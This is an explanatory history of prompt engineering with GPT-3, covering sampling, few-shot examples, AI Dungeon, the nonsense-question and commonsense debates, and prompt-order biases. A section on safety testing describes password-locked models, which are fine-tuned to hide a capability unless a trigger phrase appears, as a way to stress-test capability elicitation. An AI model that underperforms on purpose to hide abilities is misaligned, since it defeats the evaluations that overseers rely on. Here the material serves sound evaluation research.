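# What early prompt engineers learned about language models, and what became of it

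## GPT-3 and the people who learned to prompt it

Prompt engineering is the practice of wording the input to a language model so that the model produces useful text. It took shape in 2020, after OpenAI opened its model GPT-3 to selected outsiders. GPT-3 could translate, imitate known authors, and write verse or simple code, but often only after the user found wording that worked. Hobbyists, game players and beta testers searched for such wording by trial and error, shared what worked, and developed informal theories about why.

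### Predicting the next token

GPT-3 predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given any stretch of text, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. During training, the model processes an enormous body of text, and at each position the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. This lowers the average of −log P(next token | all the tokens before it), a penalty that is small when the model gave the true next token a high probability and large when it gave it a low one.

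Nobody has to label the data for this, because the right answer is whatever came next in the original document. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) concluded that the model approximates how people write in books, articles, blogs and internet comments, so a user should think about a prompt as a piece of human writing.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, May 2020) introduced GPT-3 and reported that it had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. These parameters, also called weights, stay fixed after training, so nothing a user types changes them. A model that has had only this initial training is called a base model.

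To get text out of a base model, a program picks one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats. Picking the token is called sampling, and the most important setting the user can adjust is the temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. At T = 1 these stay the same. At T = 0.5 they become about 78, 20 and 2 per cent, and at T = 2 about 47, 33 and 19. A low temperature therefore favours the likeliest continuation, which suits questions with one right answer. Raising it makes the text more varied, which suits fiction. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the likeliest tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. With top-p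 at 0.85, the program would choose between the first two tokens in the original example.

Because of sampling, the same prompt can give a good answer on one run and nonsense on the next. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the samples a user sees. Trying a prompt once gives a user only one sample, and much early prompting lore was based on only a few more.

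### Prompts, with and without examples

A prompt is the text a user gives the model to continue. Brown and colleagues sorted prompts by the number of solved examples in them. A zero-shot prompt contains only a description of the task, such as "Translate English to French", and the phrase to translate. A one-shot prompt adds one solved example. A few-shot prompt adds as many as fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100. The context window is the amount of text the model can take in at a time, which for GPT-3 was 2,048 tokens.

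Examples helped on most of the paper's tests. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The researchers called this in-context learning, because the prompt changed the model's behaviour without changing its weights. They left open whether the model learned a new task from the examples or recognised one from its training.

Before GPT-3, getting a language model to do a particular task usually meant fine-tuning it, or training it further on thousands of examples of that task. With GPT-3, a person who could not program could try to get the model to do a task by typing a paragraph, and could see the result in seconds.

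### Why a question may bring more questions

A base model continues documents, and a request is just another piece of a document. *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"* (Kahn, 2022), published in Fortune, reports an example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. When a user types a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 may well continue with a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old, and then another to explain the big bang. Leike told Axios, in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), that the model guesses at a pattern as if the words were on some random webpage. On a real page, the request could easily belong to a list of classroom exercises, where the next line would be another exercise.

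*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes several real outputs of this kind. Asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced three more story requests. Asked a question about a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, but did not pick among the outputs, and they noted that GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time. They also used no introductory text to put the model into what they called a question-answering mode. Supplying such text was the early prompters' skill. A user who wrote "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it made the document look like one in which an answer comes next.

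Later assistants behave differently because they have had further training. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write model answers to users' requests and to rank the model's own attempts, then trained GPT-3 on both. Training on example answers is called instruction tuning, and training on people's preferences between answers is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt about 71% of the time, so a good prompt closed only a limited part of the gap. Tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, as Lin stresses, so an assistant is not an untouched base model behind a removable filter.

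The changeover was gradual. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) announced that the tuned models had become the default, but an early version had been available since January 2021. Advice about "GPT-3" from 2020 therefore concerns a base model, or something close to one, while advice from 2021 may concern either a base model or a tuned one.

### The beta testers

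OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights. On 11 June 2020 it announced an API, which let customers send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and get text back. The announcement, *OpenAI API* (2020), described a private beta, open on request, and invited users to help explore the technology's "strengths and limits". Users could also type prompts into a web page called the Playground. In July, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* (2020) reported that the company was gradually giving access to selected applicants. By late September OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications, according to its *OpenAI licenses GPT-3 technology to Microsoft* (2020).

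Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that OpenAI's employees had supplied the first names on the waiting list, which skewed the first users towards the company's own circles.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, gained access to GPT-3 in June 2020, after spending a year generating poetry with its predecessor, GPT-2. Reynolds and McDonell called Branwen's collection of examples the most comprehensive survey of what GPT-3 could do. It included fiction, poetry, parodies of an internet meme and the cleanup of text copied from PDF files, along with long notes on method.

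In *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, the blogger Arram Sabeti (2020) ran something closer to an experiment. Sabeti kept a short story's title and invented author the same and varied only the line above them. One version introduced an award-winning short story and another simply a short story. A third used the words "I wrote this short story plz enjoy", and the last named the amateur site fanfiction.net. Sabeti took the first five stories from each version, at a temperature of 0.75. As Sabeti had expected, the stories introduced as award-winning had more polished sentences and the fanfiction ones had more spelling mistakes. But Sabeti was the only judge and knew which prompt had produced each story, so this is more a demonstration than a measurement. In 4 of 24 attempts, instead of a story, GPT-3 produced something like a summary or a copyright notice,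 which can also follow a story's title on the web.

Zachary Robertson approached GPT-3 from computer science. In *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Robertson (2020) led the model through a dialogue in which it broke the task of adding up a list into smaller tasks. This was an early case of asking a model to work step by step. A Twitter user called KaryoKleptid posted similar experiments on mathematics problems.

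Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell brought this work together in their 2021 paper, which cited all four as predecessors. They explained that users of the API and of a game called AI Dungeon had shared successful techniques mainly through blogs and social media. The material was so scattered that they did not attempt a full list. Instead, they turned the lore into general methods and tested some of it against the results in OpenAI's paper.

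### AI Dungeon, a distorted window

Most people who wanted to try GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 could not get into the beta, so many used it through AI Dungeon, a text adventure. Nick Walton, an undergraduate at Brigham Young University, had built the game at a hackathon in spring 2019. The player types any action, and a language model writes what happens next. According to *2019: A.I. Dungeon*, a chapter of the history *50 Years of Text Games*, the game ran on GPT-2 at first and had passed a million players by February 2020. Walton's company, Latitude, added a GPT-3 version called Dragon in June 2020.

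Dragon was cheap and easy to access. It cost $10 a month, according to Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020), and a player's account on Kaj Sotala's blog, *GPT-3 space opera* (2020), mentions a free trial week. Players soon noticed that the game would also respond to prompts that had nothing to do with dungeons, such as an interview with Gandhi, and it became an indirect way to use GPT-3.

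AI Dungeon, however, used a modified version of GPT-3. Latitude announced in *AI Dungeon: Dragon Model Upgrade* that it had fine-tuned the model on AI Dungeon data. On 2 August 2020, Walton (2020), posting on Twitter as nickwalton00, listed further differences and called the game "a poor test of GPT-3's abilities in general". Latitude disabled certain tokens, trimmed unfinished sentences and chose sampling settings to suit the game. The model received only about the last 1,000 tokens of a session, roughly half of what GPT-3 could process. When a player started from a custom prompt, Latitude used GPT-2 to generate the first passage, to stop people from using the game as free access to the API.

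The player did not see the whole prompt either. *2019: A.I. Dungeon* describes how the software sent the model each new line along with the last eight exchanges and any facts the player had pinned earlier. This improved the stories but made experiments less reliable, because a question that the player thought stood alone was actually added to the end of an adventure.

The comments under Robertson's post show the trouble this caused. A reader with Dragon switched on pasted Robertson's opening question into a new custom game. The output added some muddled steps to the question, then answered it by naming a function without explaining how the function would work. The reader asked what had gone wrong. If Walton's description already applied that day, this first passage came from GPT-2, and the reader had no way to know they were testing the wrong model. Robertson, also unaware of this, advised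 the reader to keep supplying information and not give up after one response. The advice was sound, partly because later passages would have come from GPT-3.

Findings from AI Dungeon still have some value. Latitude had adapted the model for storytelling, so that adaptation probably doesn't explain why a player could get it to do arithmetic correctly. Failures are much harder to interpret, since any of half a dozen hidden changes could have caused them.

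### Folk theories and tacit knowledge

People who use a system they cannot inspect form ideas about how it works. Lin, writing in PNAS Nexus, calls these ideas folk theories. They are informal, intuitive models, often partial and unspoken, that people use to make sense of a technology and decide how to act towards it. Researchers have them too, since "folk" refers to the style of explanation and not to the holder's expertise. Lin focuses mostly on slogans such as "just autocomplete", which present one true feature of language models as an account of the whole. The prompters' theories ran the same risk, but unlike the slogans they included advice on what to type, which anyone with access could test.

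The part of the skill that never became theory can be called tacit knowledge, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know but cannot fully put into words. A cyclist, for example, keeps their balance without being able to state the rule for it. The sociologist Harry Collins found another example in the early 1970s among laboratories trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded from written descriptions alone, and those that got one working had been in contact with people who had already built one.

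Branwen applied the term to prompting in 2020. He described prompting as more like an exercise in tacit knowledge than ordinary programming, and compared it to coaching a brilliant cat that performs the trick only when it feels like it. Robertson's reader had also asked for a basic tutorial, and Robertson replied that there probably weren't any yet. People learned by copying and altering one another's transcripts.

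A prompter may have a reliable trick but be wrong about why it works. Another may understand the model correctly but use a trick that worked only by luck the few times it was tried. Both the tricks and the explanations therefore need testing. Prompters came to believe that a failed prompt does not prove the model is incapable of the task, that examples remind the model of a task more than they teach it, and that writing out the steps improves the answer. Many also believed that certain phrases have an almost magical effect, that a model told it is an expert performs like one, and that the model imitates many authors and has no fixed character of its own.

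## When a prompt fails, has the model failed?

Early users of GPT-3 often argued over a single output. One person would post a foolish answer as proof that the model could not do something, and another would reword the question and get a good answer. In 2020 Branwen made the second person's position a rule, writing that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. This now matters to companies and governments that test models for dangerous abilities, because a model may fail a test only because the testers prompted it badly.

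### One success against many failures

If "GPT-3 can do this task" means that some prompt, with some sampling settings, gets GPT-3 to do it, then one working prompt is enough to prove the claim. A failed prompt doesn't disprove it, because there are always more prompts to try. Sabeti drew the same conclusion in July 2020, writing that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work.

Branwen compared testing GPT-3 to giving a child an IQ test. A child who dislikes the tester can easily score badly, but hardly anyone scores well by accident, so a low score deserves less trust than a high one. Branwen wanted critics to rule out four ordinary causes of failure before declaring that GPT-3 lacked an ability. The prompt might be poor, the context window might be too short, random sampling might have picked a bad token and sent the answer off course, or the division of text into tokens might hide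 the detail that mattered. For example, GPT-3 receives a long number as a few irregular chunks, and Branwen reported that its arithmetic improved enormously when users put commas in the numbers.

Better prompts fixed some of the failures reported in OpenAI's own paper. GPT-3 had scored below chance on Word in Context, a test of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. According to Branwen, better prompts raised the score above 70%. Reynolds and McDonell found that GPT-3 was also better at translation than the paper's results had suggested.

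Even so, some failures are more informative than others. The Playground could display the probability of each candidate token, not just the one it sampled. Branwen used this display on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd or even number of ones. The two possible answers stayed at almost exactly 50% each, however many solved examples Branwen added. Some other prompt might still have worked, but the even split is much better evidence of inability than one wrong answer, since even partial knowledge should have tilted the probabilities.

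### The nonsense questions

In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), the software engineer Kevin Lacker tried to find questions that would expose GPT-3 as a machine. He began every session with a prompt that OpenAI suggested for question answering, which contained five factual questions with sensible answers. GPT-3 then did well on ordinary trivia, but it also answered nonsense questions. It said that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 didn't quite know how to call a question nonsense or admit that it had no answer.

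Nick Cammarata of OpenAI responded on Twitter that the result depended on the text before the conversation. On this view, GPT-3 was only continuing the document, and in Lacker's document the AI answered everything. He wrote a new opening about a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and added two nonsense questions as examples. GPT-3 then rejected the kind of questions it had answered for Lacker, and Lacker added a link to the demonstration.

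Cammarata told Sabeti that this was one of only a few prompts tried, and that it might have worked by luck. So Sabeti ran a larger test, described in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020). The test used a longer version of the prompt and a temperature of zero, at which the program always picks the most likely token. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones.

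GPT-3 answered "yo be real" to 93% of the nonsense questions and 19% of the sensible ones. Both figures matter, because a prompt that made it say this to everything would also catch all the nonsense. GPT-3 was clearly telling two groups of questions apart, but it is less clear what the groups were. Five of the seven sensible questions it wrongly rejected were ones it could not have answered, such as a request for Larry Page's email password.

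Other mistakes came from the wording of the examples. When GPT-3 rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", Sabeti noticed that both of the prompt's questions beginning with "How" were nonsense. Sabeti added two sensible ones, and GPT-3 then explained the hard drive. That success raised the score from 28 to 29. Sabeti also wrote eight sensible versions of nonsense examples. GPT-3 rejected six, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", and the score leaves them out.

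The argument started again in June 2022, after the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published an article in The Economist with a new set of nonsense questions that GPT-3 had answered. A LessWrong user called rictic replied with *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* (2022). In the post's prompt, rictic simply told GPT-3 that a series of questions would follow, and that it should reply "yo be real" if a question was nonsense and answer it if it concerned something that had actually happened.

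Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was only separating common questions from unusual ones. To test this, Davis (2022) added three examples and a third permitted reply, "I don't know", for meaningful questions that GPT-3 couldn't answer. GPT-3 gave the reply "yo be real" to two odd but meaningful questions: whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and whether any Dutch landscape paintings are within a mile of a hot dog stand. It gave "I don't know" when asked whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address. Davis tried only about 25 questions, and judged GPT-3 better than chance but certainly not reliable. Davis also tried rictic's exact prompt on a subset of the questions. GPT-3 still rejected the ones it had rejected before, and gave wrong answers to those that had received "I don't know".

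Readers of rictic's post found similar errors, and their reruns show how much the answers depended on sampling. One reader asked for the names of President Warren Harding's great-grandparents and got "yo be real". Another repeated the question at a temperature of 0.7 and got several different sets of names, along with one more "yo be real". The second reader then generated 20 answers to each question and kept the one the model gave the highest total probability. Most of the wrongful rejections and confidently invented answers disappeared, and GPT-3 instead replied that no record existed. It still rejected the sensible question of whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla. One bad answer also makes further bad answers more likely, because earlier answers stay in the text that the model continues.

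Lacker's transcript did not show that GPT-3 was unable to flag nonsense, since Cammarata's prompt got it to do so. But the ability was narrower than it first appeared. GPT-3 could tell strange questions from ordinary ones, which often gives the same result as telling nonsense from sense. Later training made the special prompt less necessary. One commenter, who had seen GPT-3 wrongly reject several of their own questions, reported that ChatGPT handled all of them without the prompt.

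### Grape juice and bathing suits

A second dispute began in August 2020, when Marcus and Davis (2020) argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review, that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about. OpenAI had not given them access, so their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay ran the tests. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice, sniffs it, smells nothing and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer with stained trousers decides to wear a bathing suit to court, and a bailiff politely escorts the lawyer in.

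Marcus and Davis also released every result, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 runs, but called these totals "essentially meaningless" as a measure of common sense. They had designed the problems to be hard, tried them first on AI Dungeon, and dropped those that the game handled reasonably, without keeping a record of them. AI Dungeon's altered model had therefore failed on every remaining problem, while GPT-3 itself got nearly half of the runs right. This bears out Walton's warning that the game was a poor test of GPT-3.

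Summers-Stay ran nearly every problem twice, once at a temperature of zero and once at 0.7 with some other settings changed. In a version of the juice story with bleach in the glass, the drinker ended up in hospital in the first run. In the second, the drinker took a big gulp, then another, and found that it tasted OK. Whether a reader concluded that the model understood the danger of bleach could have depended on which run they saw.

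Marcus and Davis expected people to reply that a better prompt would fix the problem, and they supplied one themselves. In their longer version, they explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine, told the same story, and offered two options. GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". They objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. Only someone who already has the answer can keep rewording the question until GPT-3 gives it. They also thought the death came from GPT-3's training text, where sentences about being unable to smell a drink and drinking it anyway are often followed by something like "You are now dead".

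That explanation also fits Branwen's side of the argument. A blocked nose in a story is there for a reason, and Branwen had warned that irrelevant details in a prompt suggest to the model that they will matter. GPT-3 may have predicted a plausible story without revealing anything about its knowledge of juice. But the repaired prompt is weak evidence of that knowledge, because a coin flip would also have produced "safe" half the time. A fair test would use the new wording on many mixtures, some harmless and some not.

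The blogger Scott Alexander returned to the argument in *My Bet* (2022), where he gave six of the published failures, word for word, to a newer version of GPT-3 and scored it 4.5 out of 6. Davis and Marcus responded in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), pointing out that retesting only old failures can reveal improvement but never decline. An unchanged model that got each problem right half the time at random would succeed on four or more of six past failures in 34% of reruns.

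Davis and Marcus reran 80 problems, including ones that GPT-3 had solved in 2020. With strict grading, the newer model succeeded on 50%, against 45% of the runs two years earlier. It failed a problem its predecessor had solved, in which two of six frogs leave a log and three more join. But Davis and Marcus found it much less likely to give bizarre answers or wander off the subject. So Alexander was right that the model had improved, but testing it only on old failures exaggerated how much.

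### How a success can mislead

Branwen's rule is hard to refute because it refers to any prompt. If a defender can always blame the prompt, no failure counts against the claim that the model has the ability. And a prompt that contains the answer will nearly always work, which shows only that the model can copy. A claim of ability therefore needs some limit on what the prompt may reveal and how people may find it.

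The prompt for nonsense questions gave something away. A commenter on rictic's post argued that its announcement had made the task far easier, and used probabilities to explain why. In ordinary text, perhaps one question in 10,000 is nonsense. Once someone has announced that some of the questions will be nonsense, the chance might be one in three. These figures are guesses, but they show the size of the effect. By Bayes' rule,

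odds after reading the question = odds before reading it × strength of the evidence,

where the strength of the evidence is how many times likelier the wording would be in a nonsense question than in a sensible one. To be 80% sure that a question is nonsense, a reader needs odds of 4 to 1. Starting from one in 10,000, that takes evidence with a strength of about 40,000. Starting from one in three, which is odds of 1 to 2, a strength of 8 is enough. A crude clue might supply that much, such as "Obama" and "prime number" in the same sentence. The model still has to work out which questions are nonsense, so the result isn't empty. But it does not show the firm grasp of the subject that a person needs to object to a trick question without warning.

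People can also mislead themselves by trying many prompts and reporting the best result. Alexander wanted to know whether GPT-3 could keep track of keys that someone had left in a pub. With the first wording, GPT-3's output placed the keys in the owner's purse. With the second, the keys were gone by morning. The third, in question-and-answer form, produced the right answer. Alexander showed all three attempts, but a reader who saw only the last would have overestimated GPT-3's ability.

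A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Take a test of ten yes/no questions and a model that only guesses. Of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers, 45 have exactly eight right, 10 have nine and 1 has ten. The chance of scoring 8 or more is therefore 56/1,024, or about 5.5%. Now suppose that someone tries 20 prompts and that the guesses under each are independent. The chance that at least one prompt scores 8 or more is

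1 − (1 − 0.055)^20 ≈ 0.68.

So a person who tries 20 prompts on a model that answers at random will find one that looks good about two times in three. Real prompts tend to produce overlapping answers, so they give fewer than 20 independent chances. The remedy is to test the winning prompt on new questions. Such a model again has a 5.5% chance of scoring 8 or more on another ten questions, but less than a one-in-a-billion chance of scoring 80 or more on 100.

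Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, measured how much published results depended on the choice of prompt. Researchers had reported what models could do with a handful of examples, but had used many more to choose the prompt. Brown and colleagues, for instance, had tried different phrasings of GPT-3's prompts to raise its accuracy on validation data.

Perez and colleagues tested how well a person could choose among prompts using only the five solved examples included in each one. They used 41 types of fact, such as where a person was born, with about 12 prompts for each type, and tested nine models, the largest of which was GPT-3. One method was to put four of the examples in the prompt, measure how much probability the model gave to the fifth example's answer, repeat this with each example left out in turn, and keep the prompt with the best average.

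Prompts chosen this way scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best prompt, which the researchers identified using many additional examples. They were better than a random choice, but closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. With the largest GPT-3 model, the method found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for random choice. About one time in twenty, it chose a prompt that did roughly 40% worse than an average one.

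This result is consistent with Branwen's rule, because the best prompts did retrieve more facts from the same models. It also supports Marcus and Davis's complaint that a user can't tell in advance which wording will work. The two sides disagreed partly because Branwen was interested in what GPT-3 could do with the right prompt, and Marcus and Davis in what a person could count on getting from it.

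### Finding hidden abilities in safety tests

Many AI companies have committed to testing their models regularly for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make chemical or biological weapons. If these tests miss an ability, the company might release the model without the safeguards it needs, and a user might later find the prompt that the company missed. Elicitation means getting the best performance a model is capable of.

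In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman (2023), who worked at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, gave the prompters' rule a more careful form. Failure in one setting is not reliable evidence that a model lacks a skill, because the model often does well across the whole category of task once someone finds a suitable prompt. But one success is not strong evidence of a general ability, especially when someone picked it for a demonstration, since the model may have memorised that case. Bowman also stressed that a model's abilities can surprise its developers. OpenAI had released GPT-3 months before users discovered that it reasoned better when it wrote out its steps, and Bowman knew of no test that could rule out another such discovery.

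Evaluators therefore have to search hard for good prompts without fooling themselves in the way that Perez and colleagues described. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses separate sets of tasks for this. Evaluators may improve their prompts and software as much as they like on the development set, and then score the model on a test set. If a failure on the test set is spurious, meaning that something other than a lack of ability caused it, they can fix the fault and run the task again, or count the run as a success. All other failures count against the model. Evaluators must judge which failures are spurious, and a generous judge will overestimate the model, though for a safety test that is usually the better mistake. METR published the guidelines as part of its *Autonomy evals guide*, labelled version 0.1, and warned readers to expect many mistakes.

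None of this shows whether elicitation finds abilities that are hard to reach. Testing that requires a model with a known ability that ordinary prompts don't reveal. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built such models. They fine-tuned a model on a strong model's answers when a problem had a password before and after it, and on a weak model's answers otherwise. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the weak examples carried a wrong password, so that the model would learn to respond only to the right one.

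Anyone testing such a model with ordinary prompts would wrongly conclude that it was weak. Further training worked much better than prompting, and a few good worked solutions were often enough to restore the ability. This supports Branwen's warning that failed prompts don't prove an ability is absent. It also gives evaluators a more informative test, because a model that still fails after training on good solutions is more likely to lack the ability. However, the researchers had locked the model themselves, and if a model underperformed for some other reason, its ability might be harder to recover.

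The UK government's AI Security Institute has tried to make this work more systematic. The institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as "part science, part craft", which is close to what Branwen wrote about prompting in 2020. The methods now go well beyond wording. Testers give a model tools such as a command line, let it revise its work in stages, have several copies criticise one another, or generate many answers and choose the best. The institute cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as increasing training compute by a factor of 5 to 20 would have.

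Its checklist tells researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data from leaking into the preparation, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. Researchers report failed attempts as well as successful ones, in a shared format. This makes a negative result much easier to interpret, because readers can see whether the testers gave up after one prompt or after weeks of work. They can also see the kind of selection that made Alexander's third prompt look better than it was.

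The institute also relates its results to attackers with different levels of prompting skill, expertise and computing power. This brings together the questions that divided Branwen from Marcus and Davis. An expert team may get dangerous help from a model that gives a novice nothing useful, and a government may want to know about both cases.

Thorough elicitation takes a lot of resources, and not every model needs it. The forum post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* accepts easier tests or weak elicitation as long as the developer is running the full evaluation properly by the time a model crosses a danger threshold. This requires a safety margin, because a developer who has elicited weakly may also misjudge how far away the threshold is.

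## What examples in a prompt do

Early users noticed that including a few solved examples in a prompt usually improved GPT-3's answers, and OpenAI's tests confirmed it. People disagreed about why. Some thought the model learned the task from the examples. Others thought it had already learned the task in training, and the examples only showed it which task the user wanted.

The two accounts lead to different advice. If the model learns the task from the examples, they need to be correct, and adding more should help. If the examples only identify a task the model learned in training, a well-chosen phrase might work just as well, and no number of examples will get the model to do a task it didn't learn then.

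### Learning a task or finding it

Brown and colleagues thought a model could use the examples in a prompt in a range of ways, from recognising a familiar kind of exercise to picking up an entirely new skill. In between, a model might know the task but have to adapt to an unfamiliar format. They expected GPT-3's place in this range to vary by task. They thought it probably learned to unscramble words from the examples, but that its ability to translate had to come from training.

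The largest GPT-3 model scored 21.2 when translating French into English with no examples, 33.7 with one example and 39.2 with 64. A single pair of sentences contains almost no French, so the one example must have raised the score by 12.5 points by helping the model use French it had already learned in training.

These are BLEU scores, a standard automatic measure of translation quality. A program compares the model's output with a reference translation and calculates

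BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where p₁ is the share of the output's words that also appear in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. B equals 1 unless the output is too short, in which case it lowers the score. The program pools these counts over the whole test set. BLEU doesn't measure meaning, so a good translation in different words loses points. It also can't distinguish a bad translation from no translation at all. If a model's translations would score 36, but it leaves half the sentences in French, all four shares fall by about half and the score drops to about 18.

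Reynolds and McDonell thought that something like this was happening to GPT-3. When GPT-3 failed with OpenAI's zero-shot prompt, it often failed completely, continuing with another French sentence or printing blanks as if for a student to fill in. An instruction to translate, followed by a French sentence, doesn't rule out a second French sentence, because the passage to translate might be longer than one line. They concluded that examples mainly served for "task location", or directing the model to a task it had already learned. If so, a prompt with no examples should work just as well, as long as it left no doubt about the task.

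### The French translation test

Reynolds and McDonell's simplest prompt had "French:" and the French phrase on one line, and "English:" on the next. They compared it with OpenAI's prompt on two models from the API, Babbage and Curie, and also tried a prompt that introduced a "masterful French translator".

| Prompt | Examples | Babbage (smaller) | Curie (larger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, as published | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
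| OpenAI's, as published | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| OpenAI's, as published | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's, rerun | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's, rerun | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the colon prompt scored 33.3 with no examples, while OpenAI's prompt scored 27.9 with ten. The two prompts also differ in wording, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples. Adding ten examples to the colon prompt, whose wording already made the task clear, raised its score by only 0.1 points on Curie and 0.6 on Babbage.

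The advantage over OpenAI's prompt did not hold on Babbage, where OpenAI's prompt with ten examples scored 25.1 and the bare colon prompt scored 23.5.

Reynolds and McDonell also lacked the time and money to score more than this one task. They wrote that rewording had improved most of OpenAI's worst zero-shot prompts too, but gave no figures. OpenAI had not disclosed the sizes of Babbage and Curie, so Reynolds and McDonell had to guess which models in the original paper to compare them with. Their rerun also scored well below the published results. With one example, OpenAI's prompt scored 24.1 on Curie, against 31.4 in the original paper, perhaps because the API had changed or OpenAI had used different settings.

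API limits kept the researchers from repeating the test with 64 examples. OpenAI's published score for that test, 38.3, is higher than any they obtained, so a long list of examples may help with translation in a way that the colon prompt can't. They proposed discarding every output that wasn't an attempt at translation and checking whether the gap between zero and 64 examples closed, but they didn't run that test themselves.

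Translation could not settle the argument, because Brown and colleagues already agreed that GPT-3 had learned to translate in training. The dispute was about tasks that a model might not have learned.

### Examples that mislead

In the table, adding a single example to the colon prompt actually lowered the score by more than five points on both models. When Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs, they found that GPT-3 had treated the example as part of a continuing story, so its content affected the next translation.

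*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that examples distort answers in regular ways. In one test, GPT-3 classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Changing only the order of four examples could raise a small GPT-3 model's accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

They traced this to three biases. The model favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt and labels that appeared near its end. After three positive examples followed by one negative, it called nearly 90% of the reviews negative, although half were positive. It also favoured words common in its training text. When it sorted texts into 14 equally frequent categories, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

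The bias towards labels in the prompt explains why one example can be worse than none. In the test with 14 categories, a single example lowered the small model's accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%, because the model often repeated that example's label. On factual questions, about half of the model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, though only a quarter should have.

Zhao and colleagues corrected for these biases by measuring them. They kept the examples in the prompt but replaced the text to be judged with something meaningless, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would call this positive half the time. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. They then divided the probability of each label for a real review by its probability for the meaningless input, and chose the label with the larger result. Suppose GPT-3 gives a review a 55% chance of being positive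 and a 45% chance of being negative. The corrected scores are

positive: 0.55 / 0.618 ≈ 0.89
negative: 0.45 / 0.382 ≈ 1.18

so the answer changes to negative. The method needs no extra solved examples.

With no examples in the prompt, this correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic from 43.9% to 73.9%. Four examples without the correction raised it only to 61.0%. The model's raw answers evidently didn't reflect a good deal of what it had learned about news topics. With another of the researchers' prompts, GPT-3 ranked reviews well by how likely they were to be positive, but it called too many of them positive because the 50% threshold was too low. With a threshold of 68%, it would have been right 94% of the time.

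The correction could not replace examples on every task. It raised the zero-shot score on a test of completing factual statements from 23.5% to only 30.1%, while four examples raised it to 62.0%. The statements were like "Obama was born in", which a writer could finish with a year, a hospital or a city. The examples may have helped mainly by showing what kind of answer the test required.

An order of examples that works well with one model may work badly with another. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four examples on several models. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next largest. They also ranked the orders from best to worst for two sizes of GPT-3 and found a correlation of 0.05, which means the two rankings were almost unrelated. Adding examples raised accuracy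 but did little to reduce how much it varied with their order. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy was steady across orders on film reviews, but it varied widely when the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones.

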